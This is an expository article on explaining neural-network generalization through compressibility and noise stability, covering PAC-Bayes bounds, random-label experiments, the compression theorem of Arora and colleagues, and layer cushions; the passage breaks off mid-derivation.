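# Compressibility and fractal dimension as explanations of generalization in neural networks

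## Generalization bounds and why counting weights fails

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Generalization is the network's success on examples outside that collection. Classical statistics suggests that a model with more adjustable numbers than examples will fit random quirks of its data and predict badly, yet neural networks often have many times more weights than examples and predict well. Researchers have tried to explain this in two ways, both of which aim to show that a trained network is simpler than its number of weights would suggest. One is to compress the trained weights into a short description, and the other is to measure the fractal dimension of the path the weights follow during training. Both start from the same few definitions and the same short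 proof.

### Loss, risk and training

In classification, each input $x$ (such as an image) has a label $y$ from a fixed list of classes. The $m$ training examples are independent samples from an unknown distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$. A loss function scores a classifier $h$ on one example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The expected risk $R(h)$ is the average loss over $D$, which for the 0–1 loss is the error rate on new data. The empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss over the training set. The generalization gap is $R(h)-\hat R(h)$.

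A classifier can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, one that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap near zero and an error rate of 90%. The gap measures only how closely the training error matches $R(h)$. Nobody can compute $R(h)$ exactly because $D$ is unknown, so people estimate it on held-out test examples, but this estimate doesn't explain why the error is high or low. A generalization bound is an inequality that limits the gap, with high probability over the choice of training set, in terms of some property of the classifier or of the set of classifiers it was chosen from.

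Some bounds need a stricter count of mistakes. A network gives every class a score, and Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, define the margin as the correct class's score minus the best score of any other class. The margin loss at level $\gamma$ counts an example as an error unless its margin exceeds $\gamma$:

$$L_\gamma(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[f(x)[y]\le \gamma+\max_{j\ne y}f(x)[j]\Big],$$

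where $f(x)[j]$ is the score of class $j$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives back the ordinary error rate (with ties as errors), and the empirical version $\hat L_\gamma$ is the same count over the training set. Large margins are useful because small changes to the scores then leave the predictions alone.

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). From weights $w_k$ it moves to

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla \ell_i(w_k),$$

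where the batch is a random set of $B$ training examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. The loss here is a smooth stand-in for the 0–1 loss, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### A bound for a finite set of classifiers

Suppose someone picks a single classifier $h$ before looking at the data. Its losses on the training examples are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R(h)$, and their average should land close to $R(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality says how close. In the form that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, uses, it states that for any $t>0$

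$$\mathbb E\big[e^{tm(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\big]\le e^{mt^2/8}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$. The chance that the gap is larger than $s$ is therefore at most $e^{mt^2/8-mts}$. The exponent is smallest at $t=4s$, which leaves

$$\Pr\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)>s\big]\le e^{-2ms^2}.$$

This does not yet cover a trained classifier. Training looks at the data, and among many candidates it tends to pick one whose training error is low partly by luck. The way around this is to require that no classifier in the whole set $H$ has a large gap. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance of a gap above $s$ anywhere in $H$ is at most $|H|e^{-2ms^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,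 every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound holds however training chose $h$, and it is quite usable for small sets of classifiers. Alquier works out a case with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples. At 95% confidence the right-hand side is about 0.062, so a classifier with an error of 0.26 on the sample has an error rate below 0.322 on new data.

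Neural networks also form a finite set, because a computer stores each weight to finite precision. Specifying one member of $H$ takes $\log_2|H|$ bits, so the bound depends on description length. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires $\ln|H|+3.0\le 2\times 50{,}000\times 0.01=1{,}000$. This allows about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, which is roughly two sentences of plain text. A network with 20 million weights at 32 bits each takes 640 million bits, which gives a bound of about 67. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous and holds for any predictor.

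Modest compression leaves the bound vacuous. Cutting every weight to a single bit still gives a bound near 12. At 32 bits per weight, lowering the bound to 1 would take about 220 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous for any network that takes more than about 144,000 bits to describe, or 4,500 weights at 32 bits each.

### Weighting the classifiers in advance

The derivation above gives every classifier an equal share, $\delta/|H|$, of the allowed failure probability. Nothing requires equal shares. Choose weights $P(h)$ that sum to at most 1, choose them before seeing the data, and let $h$ fail with probability $\delta P(h)$. Solving $e^{-2ms(h)^2}=\delta P(h)$ and applying the union bound again gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ at once,

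$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Equal weights $P(h)=1/|H|$ give back the earlier bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) states the weighted bound for any countable set, including infinite ones. This bound depends on $P(h)$ for the individual classifier instead of the size of the set. Any code fixed before training supplies such weights. If the code uses $b(h)$ bits for $h$, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then $P(h)=2^{-b(h)}$ is a valid choice. A network with 20 million weights can therefore have a bound of 0.1, provided its codeword is no longer than 1,440 bits. Someone who picks the code after training can give any network a one-bit codeword, but the proof then fails.

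The inequality holds for every choice of $P$, though a poor choice makes the bound loose. Wilson stresses that the training algorithm need not use $P$. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that this hides an assumption. The bound is small only if $P$ gives large weight to networks that fit the data, and whether it does depends on the learning problem, which the theorem does not address. The objection seems right, but a small bound computed for a particular trained network is valid without any further assumption about simplicity. It remains unexplained why training on real images produces networks with short codes.

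### PAC-Bayes bounds

With real-valued weights a smooth $P$ gives any single network probability zero, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by replacing the single network with a distribution $Q$ over networks; to predict, one draws a network from $Q$. The cost of $Q$ is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

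with densities in place of probabilities in the continuous case. It is zero when $Q=P$ and positive otherwise. The computer scientist David McAllester proved the first such bounds. In the form that Alquier gives for the 0–1 loss, for a $P$ fixed before the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $Q$ simultaneously,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac52\ln m+8}{2m-1}}.$$

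If the set of classifiers is countable and $Q$ puts all its probability on one classifier $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$, and the bound reduces to the weighted bound up to small terms.

Normal distributions show what this buys. Let $P$ be centered at some starting weights $w_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and let $Q$ be centered at the trained weights $w$ with standard deviation $s$. For $d$ weights,

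$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac d2\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right).$$

When $s=\sigma$, the second term vanishes and the number of weights no longer appears explicitly. If the network works only when its weights are exact to many digits, $s$ must be tiny and the second term grows in proportion to $d$. So a network that stays accurate when noise is added to its weights can have a much smaller bound.

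Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach to calculate numerical bounds. Starting from the weights that SGD found, they ran SGD again to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound, adjusting both the center and the spread of $Q$. On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they obtained bounds of 16–22% on the error rate. To their knowledge, these were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than examples. The bounds were still loose, since held-out data gave bounds of about 3%, and they applied to the randomized network.

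### The random-label experiments

One defense of the classical bounds is that SGD reaches only a small part of what an architecture can express, so the relevant set is much smaller than $H$. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks on it without changing the training settings.

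A small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% in training and 85.75% on test images. Changing only the labels therefore raised the gap between training and test accuracy from about 0.14 to about 0.90. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the random training labels right. This capacity is less surprising given a theorem in the same paper, which shows that a two-layer network with $2m+d$ weights can fit any labeling of $m$ points in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights.

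Now consider any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples. It has to hold in both runs, so it cannot be below about 0.90 for the true labels either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three standard measures cannot explain the result:

- VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way.
- Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the set can match random labels, and which here is close to its maximum.
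- Uniform stability, the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause. It takes no account of how the labels are distributed.

Explicit regularization, meaning techniques added to training to discourage overfitting, does not explain this generalization. The network reached 85.75% accuracy without any, and adding random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised that only to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with all regularizers and 59.80% without, but even the lower figure is far above the chance level of 0.1%.

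The experiments do not contradict the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that covers every possible distribution requires a simple set of classifiers, but a very rich set may still do well on particular data. The experiments also do not affect bounds that depend on the trained network itself. Zhang and colleagues wrote that a precise measure under which these networks are simple had yet to be found. Wilson replies that the weighted and PAC-Bayes bounds provide one, since their values can differ between the two runs. Counting bits supports this reply. Ten classes and 50,000 images allow $10^{50{,}000}$ labelings, so for nearly all of them a network that reproduces the labels needs a codeword of about 166,000 bits or more, whatever the code. The weighted bound then exceeds 1, as it should. True labels have patterns, so the codeword for a network that reproduces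 them need not be that long.

### Two replacements for the weight count

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, look for a short description of the final weights. If a classifier with $q$ parameters, each taking one of $r$ values, nearly matches the trained network's scores on the training set, then $q\ln r$ can replace $\ln|H|$ in the bound. Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, look instead at the path that SGD takes. The reasoning is that SGD reaches only a thin subset of the possible weight settings, so the number of small balls needed to cover that subset can replace $|H|$. The rate at which this number grows as the balls shrink is a dimension, which can be fractional and far below the number of weights. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026),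 in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, set out this reasoning for a family of later results. Unlike a set of classifiers fixed in advance, the path depends on the training data, so these bounds generally need an extra term for that dependence, such as the mutual information between the data and the path.

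## What it means for a trained network to be compressible

The bound for a finite set of classifiers is vacuous when the set contains every network with a given architecture. Arora and colleagues apply the bound to a much smaller set. Some member of this set must produce scores close to the trained network's on the training examples, but the trained network itself need not belong to the set.

### The definition

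Let $f$ be the trained classifier, $S$ the training set and $f(x)[y]$ the score that $f$ gives class $y$ on input $x$. Let $G=\{g_A: A\in\mathcal A\}$ be a set of simpler classifiers, each specified by a list of parameter values $A$. The classifier $f$ is $(\gamma,S)$-compressible via $G$ if some $A\in\mathcal A$ satisfies

$$|f(x)[y]-g_A(x)[y]|\le\gamma\quad\text{for every }x\in S\text{ and every class }y.$$

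The condition covers only training inputs, so $f$ and $g_A$ may disagree completely elsewhere. It requires that a suitable $A$ exist, but not that there be a fast way to find it. The size of $\gamma$ means little by itself, because multiplying every score by ten changes no prediction but makes every difference ten times larger. The definition is useful only if $\gamma$ is small compared with the margins of $f$.

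A second version adds a helper string $s$, which is any information fixed before anyone looks at the training data. The simpler classifiers are then $g_{A,s}$, and the description of $A$ need not include $s$. For example, if $s$ is the random initial weights, $A$ has to encode only the difference between the final and initial weights, which may take fewer bits than encoding the final weights.

### The theorem and its proof

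Suppose that $A$ consists of $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each. Theorem 2.1 of Arora and colleagues states that if $f$ is $(\gamma,S)$-compressible via $G$, with or without a helper string, then, for some constant $C$ and with high probability over the $m$ training examples,

$$L_0(g_A)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+C\sqrt{q\ln r/m}.$$

The left side is the error rate of the compressed classifier on new data, not that of $f$. On the right, $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples on which $f$ has margin at most $\gamma$.

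The proof starts by counting. There are at most $r^q$ settings of the parameters, so $\ln|G|\le q\ln r$. The finite-set bound then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g\in G$ satisfies

$$L_0(g)\le\hat L_0(g)+\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $\delta=r^{-q}$, the square root becomes $\sqrt{q\ln r/m}$. The inequality holds for all of $G$ at once, so it holds for $g_A$ even though the choice of $A$ depends on the data. The same argument works with a helper string $s$, because for any fixed $s$ there are still at most $r^q$ classifiers, and the training examples are still independent of them.

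The last step is to replace $\hat L_0(g_A)$ with a quantity that depends on $f$. The paper's appendix uses $\hat L_0(g_A)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)$, on the grounds that $g_A$ is right wherever $f$ has a margin of at least $\gamma$, but this margin is too small by a factor of two. Compression may lower the correct class's score by $\gamma$ and also raise a rival's score by $\gamma$, so the margin can shrink by $2\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$, scores of 0.60 for the correct class and 0.45 for a rival can become 0.50 and 0.55, which makes the prediction wrong even though the original margin was 0.15. The correct inequality is $\hat L_0(g_A)\le\hat L_{2\gamma}(f)$.

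Writing $2\gamma$ in the theorem fixes the problem, as does keeping $\gamma$ there and requiring compression to within $\gamma/2$. If the number of parameters grows as $1/\gamma^2$, as in the example below, the second option multiplies $q$ by four and the square root by two, which a larger $C$ absorbs. In *Compression Implies Generalization*, Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) compress to within $\gamma/8$.

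Two extensions make the theorem easier to apply. First, if the scores are close on all but a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples, $g_A$ may misclassify every example in that fraction, so the bound grows by $\zeta$. Second, if $q$ depends on the trained network, each value of $q$ can be assigned a share $\delta/(q(q+1))$ of the failure probability. These shares sum to $\delta$, and the change adds $\ln(q(q+1))$ to $q\ln r$. For 50,000 examples and a gap of 0.1, the bound allows about 1,440 bits (1,000 nats), enough for roughly 360 parameters with 16 possible values each, and the extra term takes up about 12 of the 1,000 nats.

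### A linear classifier with a large margin

Arora and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a linear classifier for two classes. The classifier has a weight vector $c\in\mathbb R^h$ of length 1 and predicts the sign of $c\cdot x$ for inputs $x$ of length 1. Labels are $y=\pm1$, and every training example satisfies $y(c\cdot x)\ge\gamma$. The classifier has only one score, $c\cdot x$, so changing it by less than $\gamma$ cannot alter a training prediction.

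The compression algorithm keeps each coordinate $c_i$ independently with probability $p_i=8c_i^2/\gamma^2$, rescales those it keeps to $\hat c_i=c_i/p_i=\gamma^2/(8c_i)$, and sets the rest to zero. It leaves a coordinate unchanged if $p_i$ would exceed 1. Since the squares $c_i^2$ sum to 1, the expected number of coordinates kept is at most $8/\gamma^2$. For a margin of $\gamma=0.1$, this bound is 800, however many coordinates $c$ has. At this margin, if $c$ has a million coordinates of 0.001 each, each one is kept with probability 0.0008 and, if kept, rescaled to 1.25.

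This drastic change has little effect on the score of any particular input $u$. The mean of $\hat c_i$ is $p_i\cdot c_i/p_i=c_i$, so the score is right on average. Its variance is small too:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat c_i)=p_i(1-p_i)\frac{c_i^2}{p_i^2}\le\frac{c_i^2}{p_i}=\frac{\gamma^2}{8},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat c\cdot u)=\sum_i u_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat c_i)\le\frac{\gamma^2}{8}.$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity differs from its mean by $\gamma$ or more with probability at most its variance divided by $\gamma^2$. The sparse classifier therefore keeps the right sign on a given training input with probability at least 7/8.

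If each surviving coordinate needs 8 bits for its value and 20 for its position among a million coordinates, the total is 22,400 bits, and with 50,000 examples the square-root term is about 0.39. Storing all million coordinates at 8 bits each would raise that term to 7.4. But the sparse classifier may be wrong on an eighth of the training examples, which raises the bound to about 0.52, no better than guessing between two classes. Lowering the failure probability to $\eta$ this way takes about $1/(\eta\gamma^2)$ coordinates, or 10,000 for $\eta=0.01$. Even with the best tradeoff between failure probability and number of coordinates, the bound shrinks only as $(1/\gamma^2m)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

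Chebyshev's inequality is not the only obstacle, because the sparse classifier does fail on some inputs. For example, an input may lie almost entirely along coordinate $i$, where $c_i=0.001$, and get its margin of 0.1 from the other coordinates. If coordinate $i$ is kept, its new value of 1.25 changes the score by more than ten times the margin. This happens with probability 0.0008, so among 50,000 such inputs along different coordinates, about 40 are affected.

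A random rotation removes this problem. Rotating both $c$ and the inputs leaves every product $c\cdot x$ unchanged but spreads each vector evenly over the coordinates. In a million dimensions, a rotated input has coordinates of around 0.001, and a typical coordinate kept from $c$ contributes about 0.001 to the score. Once the very smallest coordinates of $c$ have been dropped, the error is a sum of hundreds of small independent terms, and the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of coordinates kept. Writing down the rotation would take far more bits than writing down $c$, so the rotation has to go in the helper string.

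The version Arora and colleagues prove uses a random projection. The helper string holds $k$ random Gaussian vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, the parameters are the products $z_i=v_i\cdot c$, and the compressed classifier is $\hat c=\frac1k\sum_i z_iv_i$. With $k=16\ln(1/\eta)/\gamma^2$, compression changes the score of a given input by more than $\gamma$ with probability at most $\eta$. Setting $\eta=1/m$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{1/(\gamma^2m)}$, again up to logarithms, and the dimension $h$ affects the bound at most through those logarithms.

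The constants are poor, however. For $\gamma=0.1$ and 50,000 examples, $k$ is about 17,300, and even at 4 bits per number the bound is about 0.69. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) later determined how the error of such classifiers depends on the margin and the number of examples. Its proof also projects at random and rounds to a grid. When every training example has margin $\gamma$, the error rate is at most a constant times $\ln(e\gamma^2m)/(\gamma^2m)$, plus a small term for the confidence level. A matching lower bound shows that only the constant can be improved.

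### A network that has memorized random labels

A sound definition of compressibility must exclude a network that has merely memorized its data. Suppose the labels of $m$ training inputs are coin tosses and a network reproduces all of them. Its error rate is 0 on the training data and 50% on new coin-toss labels, so its generalization gap is 0.5.

As with random labels on CIFAR-10, there are too few short descriptions to cover all the labelings. Once the inputs, the helper string and the decoding rule are fixed, each description produces one labeling. Fewer than $2^{m-c+1}$ descriptions have at most $m-c$ bits, and there are $2^m$ equally likely labelings, so the chance that any of these descriptions reproduces the labels is below $2^{-c+1}$. For 50,000 labels, the chance that 49,979 bits are enough is less than one in a million. A description of $m$ bits makes the square-root term $\sqrt{\ln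 2/2}\approx0.59$, which is above the true gap. The theorem implies that a gap of 0.5 requires at least $0.72m$ bits, which is a weaker result than the counting argument gives.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) extends the count to networks that output probabilities and fit the labels imperfectly. For random labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the network's description and the corrections to its predictions together take at least $m-\log_2(1/\delta)-2$ bits. The 50,000 real labels of CIFAR-10 can be compressed much further, from 20.3 kilobytes in raw form to 8.6 kilobytes for the paper's best network and its corrections.

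The count also shows why the helper string must be fixed before the data are seen. Suppose $s$ is the list of training labels, and the compressed classifier looks up its answers in $s$. The classifier has no parameters, so the formula gives a gap near zero, although the true gap is 0.5. The proof fails because the classifier now depends on the examples used to test it. A random string fixed in advance is allowed, since the count applies to every fixed $s$. Choosing the best of $2^k$ random strings after seeing the data enlarges the set of classifiers by a factor of $2^k$, which adds $k$ bits to the classifier's description. Finding a string that matches $m$ random labels takes around $2^m$ tries, which adds back the $m$ bits that the helper string was meant to save.

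The limit applies to the total number of bits, so a memorizing network can still shrink by a large factor. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, trained 56-layer networks on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with varying shares of random labels, then set small weights to zero. Removing half the weights barely reduced any network's training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. Networks trained with more random labels deteriorated faster only after more than half the weights were removed.

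Measurements of memory capacity suggest why trained networks can be compressed so much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings and found that they stored about 3.8 bits per weight at 32-bit precision and 3.5 at 16-bit. A 32-bit model filled with noise could therefore be compressed by a factor of up to eight. For small models trained on random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the capacity at only about 0.8 bits per weight, which would allow a factor of up to 40. A large compression factor is thus weak evidence of generalization unless the compressed size in bits is small compared with the number of training examples.

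### Other meanings of compression and stability

In learning theory, "compression" usually means sample compression, in which a few of the training examples encode the classifier. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with rectangles. Suppose the positive examples are the points inside an unknown upright rectangle. The smallest upright rectangle around the positive training points is determined by at most four of them, one per side, so those four are enough to redraw it and recover every training label.

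The proof that this implies generalization is again a union bound. Once the $k$ examples to keep are chosen, the classifier is independent of the other $m-k$, which serve as fresh test data. There are $\binom mk$ ways to choose them, so $\ln\binom mk$ replaces $\ln|G|$. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a form of the bound in which keeping four examples out of 50,000 gives a gap of at most about 0.023 at 95% confidence. The rectangle's corners can be arbitrary real numbers, without rounding, because they come from the training data, which Arora and colleagues' decoder cannot access. Neither method works for memorized noise, since a set of classifiers that can label $d$ points in every possible way needs at least $d/5$ retained examples.

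Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every learnable set of two-class classifiers has a sample compression scheme whose size depends only on its VC dimension $d$. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that every such set does, with a size exponential in $d$. In November 2026 Cai and colleagues lowered the size to order $d^2\log^2 d$ with a proof that an AI system found autonomously. The conjecture that order $d$ suffices remains open.

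Engineers compress networks mostly because storage and computing power are limited, as Zhou and colleagues note. A compressed network on a phone has to be small or fast to run, and its helper data also take up space. The projected linear classifier would be useless there because, although its description is short, $\hat c$ has as many nonzero coordinates as $c$ and takes as much computation to run.

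"Stability" also has an older meaning, uniform stability, in which replacing one training example barely changes the loss. This is a property of the algorithm across many possible training sets, whereas compressibility concerns one classifier and one training set. Neither implies the other. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same large random network is perfectly stable, but that network may have no short description without a helper string. An algorithm that always predicts the more common training label returns a classifier that takes one bit to describe, but when the labels are almost tied, replacing one example can reverse every prediction. Arora and colleagues compress networks using a different kind of stability, which they test by adding noise inside the trained network while keeping the training examples fixed.

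## Noise stability: compressing a network layer by layer

Compressing one layer introduces an error that passes through every later layer, so how much the layer can be compressed depends on how much the later layers amplify that error. An earlier bound assumes worst-case amplification at every layer, which makes the bound enormous. Arora and colleagues instead measure how noise changes as it passes through the trained network.

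### A bound from the norms of the layers

Take a fully connected network with $d$ layers and at most $h$ units per layer. Layer $i$ computes

$$x^i=A^i\phi(x^{i-1}),$$

where $A^i$ is its weight matrix, $x^0=x$ is the input and $x^d$ holds the class scores. The function $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative coordinates with zero.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest is the spectral norm $\|A\|_2$, and the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The stable rank, $\|A\|_F^2/\|A\|_2^2$, lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and is small when a few singular values account for most of the sum of squares.

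Behnam Neyshabur and coauthors proved in 2017 that the generalization gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,d^2\max_{x\in S}\|x\|^2\,\prod_{i}\|A^i\|_2^2\,\sum_{i}\|A^i\|_F^2/\|A^i\|_2^2}{\gamma^2m}},$$

up to logarithms. Arora and colleagues rederive this by compression. In each layer they delete every singular value below $\delta\|A\|_2$. If $r$ values remain, then $r\delta^2\|A\|_2^2\le\|A\|_F^2$, so $r$ is at most the stable rank divided by $\delta^2$. A matrix of rank $r$ is a product of an $h\times r$ and an $r\times h$ matrix, which takes $2hr$ numbers instead of $h^2$.

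The deletion changes the layer's output by at most $\delta\|A\|_2$ times the length of its input. The layers above multiply that error by at most the product of their spectral norms, since ReLU never enlarges a difference. Keeping the scores within $\gamma$ therefore requires $\delta$ of order $\gamma/(d\|x\|\prod_i\|A^i\|_2)$. Because the rank depends on $1/\delta^2$, the bound contains the square of the product of spectral norms.

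This product can be very large even in a randomly initialized network. Suppose the network has 19 layers with independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/h$, a standard choice that keeps signals at roughly the same length from layer to layer. For large $h$, each spectral norm is close to $2\sqrt2$, so the product is about $3.8\times10^8$ and its square about $1.4\times10^{17}$. A signal could grow by the full product only if it lined up with the direction that each matrix stretches most, whereas a typical signal hardly grows.

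Bounds that multiply Frobenius norms are even worse. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that if every matrix has spectral norm 1 and $r$ equal nonzero singular values, such a bound requires around $r^d$ examples.

### Noise sensitivity and the layer cushion

Noise sensitivity compares what a map does to noise with what it does to the signal. For a map $M$ and an input $x$, it is

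$$\psi(M,x)=\mathbb E_\xi\left[\frac{\|M(x+\xi\|x\|)-M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right],$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If $M$ is a matrix, the expected numerator is $\|x\|^2\,\mathbb E\|M\xi\|^2=\|x\|^2\|M\|_F^2$, so

$$\psi(M,x)=\frac{\|M\|_F^2\|x\|^2}{\|Mx\|^2}.$$

The quantity $\psi$ is at least the stable rank, because $\|Mx\|\le\|M\|_2\|x\|$. With $h$ input coordinates, the noise starts with $h$ times the squared length of the signal, so the matrix suppresses noise relative to the signal whenever $\psi<h$.

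Write $z=\phi(x^{i-1})$ for the vector that layer $i$ receives when the network's input is $x$. The layer cushion is the smallest value of the following ratio over the training set:

$$\mu_i=\min_{x\in S}\frac{\|A^iz\|}{\|A^i\|_F\,\|z\|}.$$

Thus $1/\mu_i^2$ is the layer's highest noise sensitivity on the training set. A large cushion means that the layer transmits its actual inputs more strongly than it would a random vector.

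For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|A\|_F=\sqrt{101}\approx10.05.$$

The input $(1,0)$ lies along the top direction and produces an output of length 10, so its cushion is $10/10.05=0.995$. The input $(0,1)$ produces an output of length 1, so its cushion is 0.0995. Standard Gaussian noise on either input adds noise with an expected squared length of 101 to the output. This is about equal to the squared signal of 100 for the first input, and 101 times the squared signal for the second. If the training set contains both inputs, the layer's cushion is the smaller value, 0.0995.

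The squared cushion averages $1/h$ for an input pointing in a random direction. A wide layer with a cushion well above $1/\sqrt h$ is therefore far better aligned with its inputs than it would be with random ones.

### Noise in the layers above

Three more quantities describe how noise propagates through later layers. Let $J^{i,j}$ be the Jacobian (matrix of partial derivatives) at $x^i$ of the map $M^{i,j}$ from layer $i$ to layer $j$. A ReLU network without biases is piecewise linear, with $x^j=J^{i,j}x^i$. The same matrix multiplies small noise added to $x^i$, as long as the noise doesn't switch any unit between zero and positive.

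The interlayer cushion applies the definition of the layer cushion to several layers at once:

$$\mu_{i,j}=\min_{x\in S}\frac{\|J^{i,j}x^i\|}{\|J^{i,j}\|_F\,\|x^i\|}.$$

The minimal interlayer cushion $\mu_{i\to}$ is the smallest interlayer cushion from layer $i$ over all $j\ge i$. When $j=i$, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, whose cushion is $1/\sqrt{h^i}$ for a layer with $h^i$ units, so $\mu_{i\to}$ cannot exceed that value.

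Activation contraction $c$ measures how much signal ReLU removes. It is the smallest number such that $\|\phi(x^i)\|\ge\|x^i\|/c$ for every layer and training input. If half the units are positive and are about as large in magnitude as the negative ones, $c$ is about $\sqrt2$.

Interlayer smoothness $\rho_\delta$ measures how nearly linear the network stays under the noise $\xi$ that compression of earlier layers creates. It is the largest number such that, with probability $1-\delta$ over that noise, every training input and every pair $i<j$ satisfy

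$$\|M^{i,j}(x^i+\xi)-J^{i,j}(x^i+\xi)\|\le\frac{\|\xi\|\,\|x^j\|}{\rho_\delta\|x^i\|}.$$

(The paper's definition has "smallest", which must be a slip, since a larger $\rho_\delta$ is the stronger condition.)

### Projecting a layer onto random sign matrices

Arora and colleagues' Algorithm 1 compresses a weight matrix $A$ in three steps:

1. Before seeing the data, draw $k$ matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ of the same shape as $A$, with each entry $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and put them in the helper string.
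2. Store the $k$ numbers $\langle A,M_l\rangle$, each the sum of the entrywise products of $A$ and $M_l$.
3. Rebuild the layer as $\hat A=\frac1k\sum_l\langle A,M_l\rangle M_l$.

This is the random projection used earlier for linear classifiers, applied to a matrix. The entries of $M_l$ are independent with mean 0 and square 1, so $\langle A,M_l\rangle M_l$ equals $A$ on average. With $k=\log(1/\eta)/\varepsilon^2$, any fixed vectors $u$ and $v$ satisfy

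$$|u^\top(\hat A-A)v|\le\varepsilon\|A\|_F\|u\|\|v\|$$

except with probability $\eta$.

Suppose $A$ is $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ and $k=10{,}000$, a hundredth of the number of entries in $A$. The error $\hat A-A$ has a Frobenius norm about ten times that of $A$, so the individual entries of $\hat A$ are poor approximations of those of $A$. But the error is spread evenly over a million directions, so for fixed unit vectors $u$ and $v$ it changes $u^\top Av$ by only about $0.01\|A\|_F$.

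For a unit input, the error over all 1,000 output coordinates has length about $0.32\|A\|_F$. The signal is about three times as long as the error when the input's cushion is near 1, but only about a tenth as long when the cushion is at the chance level of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$. The same compression can therefore be tolerable or ruinous, depending on the input's cushion.

### The parameter count and the bound

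The proof follows the error from layer $i$ up to a later layer $j$. Write $\Delta=\hat A^i-A^i$ and suppose for now that the lower layers are exact. Then

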